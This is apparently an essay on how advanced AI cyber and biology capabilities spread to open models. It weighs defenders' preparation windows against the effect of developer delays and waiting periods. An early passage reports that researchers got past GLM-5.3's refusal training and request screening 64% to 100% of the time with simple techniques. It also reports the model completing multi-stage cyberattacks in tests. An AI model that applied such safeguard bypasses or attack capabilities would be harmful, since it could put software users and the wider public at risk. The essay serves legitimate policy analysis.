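GLM-5.3 seems to have come close to Mythos Preview without clearly matching it. In Anthropic's study *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, which was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model but still behind the leaders, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The lag on Epoch AI's hacking index, reported in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, would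 also put GLM-5.3 slightly behind Mythos Preview if the lag is counted back from GLM-5.3's release. A model close to Mythos Preview still arrived within AISI's range of four to seven months, which AISI had warned might not hold for so large a jump.

Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to refuse malicious tasks and built systems to screen requests. Fasano and colleagues got past these safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and its choice of techniques could have favoured Anthropic's models.

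The months after the release were turbulent but not disastrous. So many critical flaws came to light in October, including in the software platform GitLab, that people began to call the month "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisits Nathan Lambert's earlier claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had been open from the start. Lambert had argued that GLM-5.3 was just as capable and that little had changed more than a month after its release. By the end of October Lambert still mostly believed this, but was nervous about it and thought "fine" might be the wrong word for a period of expensive repairs.

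Lambert's comparison leaves out what defenders did between April and September. Attackers got GLM-5.3 after Mozilla had repaired its 271 flaws and other companies had repaired many more. If Mythos Preview had been released openly in the spring, attackers would have had it before that work began. The absence of a catastrophe in the autumn is therefore weak evidence about what would have happened in the spring. It is also weak evidence that the months of preparation prevented any harm, because nobody knows how many of the repaired flaws attackers would have found. A surge in disclosures is equally ambiguous, since disclosures rise both when defenders are finding flaws and when attackers are.

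### Biology

A software company can write a patch in weeks and send it to millions of computers, but there is no similarly fast way to protect people from a disease. Even the rushed Covid-19 vaccines took about 11 months to get from genetic sequence to first American authorisation. If a capability spreads after six months, a vaccine developed at that pace would be authorised about five months too late, and only then could people outside trials start getting doses. A company also can't finish a vaccine in advance for a pathogen that nobody has identified.

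Toner therefore suggests broader measures, such as:

- screening orders for synthetic DNA;
- developing vaccines and antiviral drugs that work against many pathogens;
- stockpiling protective equipment;
- expanding systems that detect outbreaks.

These take very different amounts of time. A government can buy masks within months if factories have capacity, while a universal flu vaccine has been a research goal for decades. Toner, who is not a biologist, offers the list as a sketch.

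Delaying a capability's spread by a month helps most where defences are late and a single successful attack could kill many people, and biology meets both conditions. If defences against a biological threat take 36 months to build and the capability spreads after 6, there are 30 months of exposure. Delaying the spread by another 6 months would cut that to 24. In software, half of all systems are ready after about 3.3 months on the table's more favourable figures, so a further delay would not help them, though it would help the slowest.

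But no developer is likely to hold a capability back for 36 months while its cost keeps falling, so most of the preparation has to begin before the capability exists. Better forecasting, Toner's second way of lengthening the buffer, therefore matters more in biology than in software. Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that could help novices make known pathogens, because developers' own tests showed that such models were close. Part of that buffer may since have passed, as some open models came close to human experts in OpenAI's 2025 biology tests. These scores don't show that a novice could succeed in a laboratory, but they are a reason to prepare before there is clearer proof.

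Heim and Pilz also think that some fields, possibly including biotechnology, may greatly favour attackers even when defenders have better models. For such fields, they advise governments to prepare ways to delay the spread substantially, including tighter control of access to computing. Toner's objection to indefinite restrictions still applies, because the controls would have to reach more people every year. A restriction that lasts a few years while defences are built is easier to justify than a permanent one.

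### What a developer's own delay buys

In late 2026, Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, by at least six weeks for its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explaining that it wanted time to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

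The AI Futures Project estimated that the same six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 5–7% of the delay. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), it adds that this is probably a slight underestimate.

The gap exists mainly because Anthropic's research continued. Its staff could keep testing better methods and using existing models to help, so the model that starts training in January can include improvements that a November model would have missed. The two figures also measure different things. A company with a three-month lead loses half of it in a six-week delay, even if the world reaches dangerous capabilities almost as soon as it would have without the delay.

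Under a waiting period, by contrast, a developer doesn't use a new frontier model to improve later models for a set time after training it. Amodei proposes a legal requirement of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic will try 14 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, and Lifland calculate much larger estimates for waiting periods.

| Delay | What it postpones | Estimated postponement |
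|---|---|---|
| Six weeks, before one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14 days, after every new model | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14 days, after every new model | AI that can do nearly all office work | About 4 weeks |
| 14 days, after every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60 days, after every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |
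| 60–90 days, after every new model | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 months |
| 60–90 days, after every new model | AI that can do nearly all office work | 3.5–5 months |

The waiting periods add more time because they recur with every model and slow the process of using each model to help build the next. They don't stop it, since researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. All the estimates rely on the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so their rough agreement isn't independent confirmation. The ranges around their medians are also very wide.

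None of this satisfies people who want a much longer slowdown. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, says the 14-day wait is so inadequate that it leaves him nearly speechless. Waiting 14 days for each of six generations of models would add only 84 days, well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped pacing might provide. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian governments might then build powerful AI first.

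For defenders, the timing of a delay matters as well as its length. Postponing pretraining doesn't lengthen the preparation window, because defenders also get the model later. The window may shrink if open-weight developers keep working in the meantime. Giving defenders a finished model early and delaying its general release, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, lengthens the window.

Postponing pretraining can still protect the window if the company uses the time to secure its weights. A thief who published a new model's weights would end its window at once. To use invented numbers, if such a theft would deprive defenders of a 180-day window and six weeks of security work made it 5 percentage points less likely, the expected gain would be 9 days. That is at least three times the gain the AI Futures Project estimates from the delay itself. The security work would also protect later models.

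Short delays may also affect other companies in ways the estimates leave out. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that rivals copy responsible practices when these help a company recruit, and says Anthropic asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. The evidence is Amodei's own experience, and a costly delay is harder to copy than a popular policy. Lifland values the 14-day wait for a more modest reason, that it lets a company practise pacing before a longer delay is needed.
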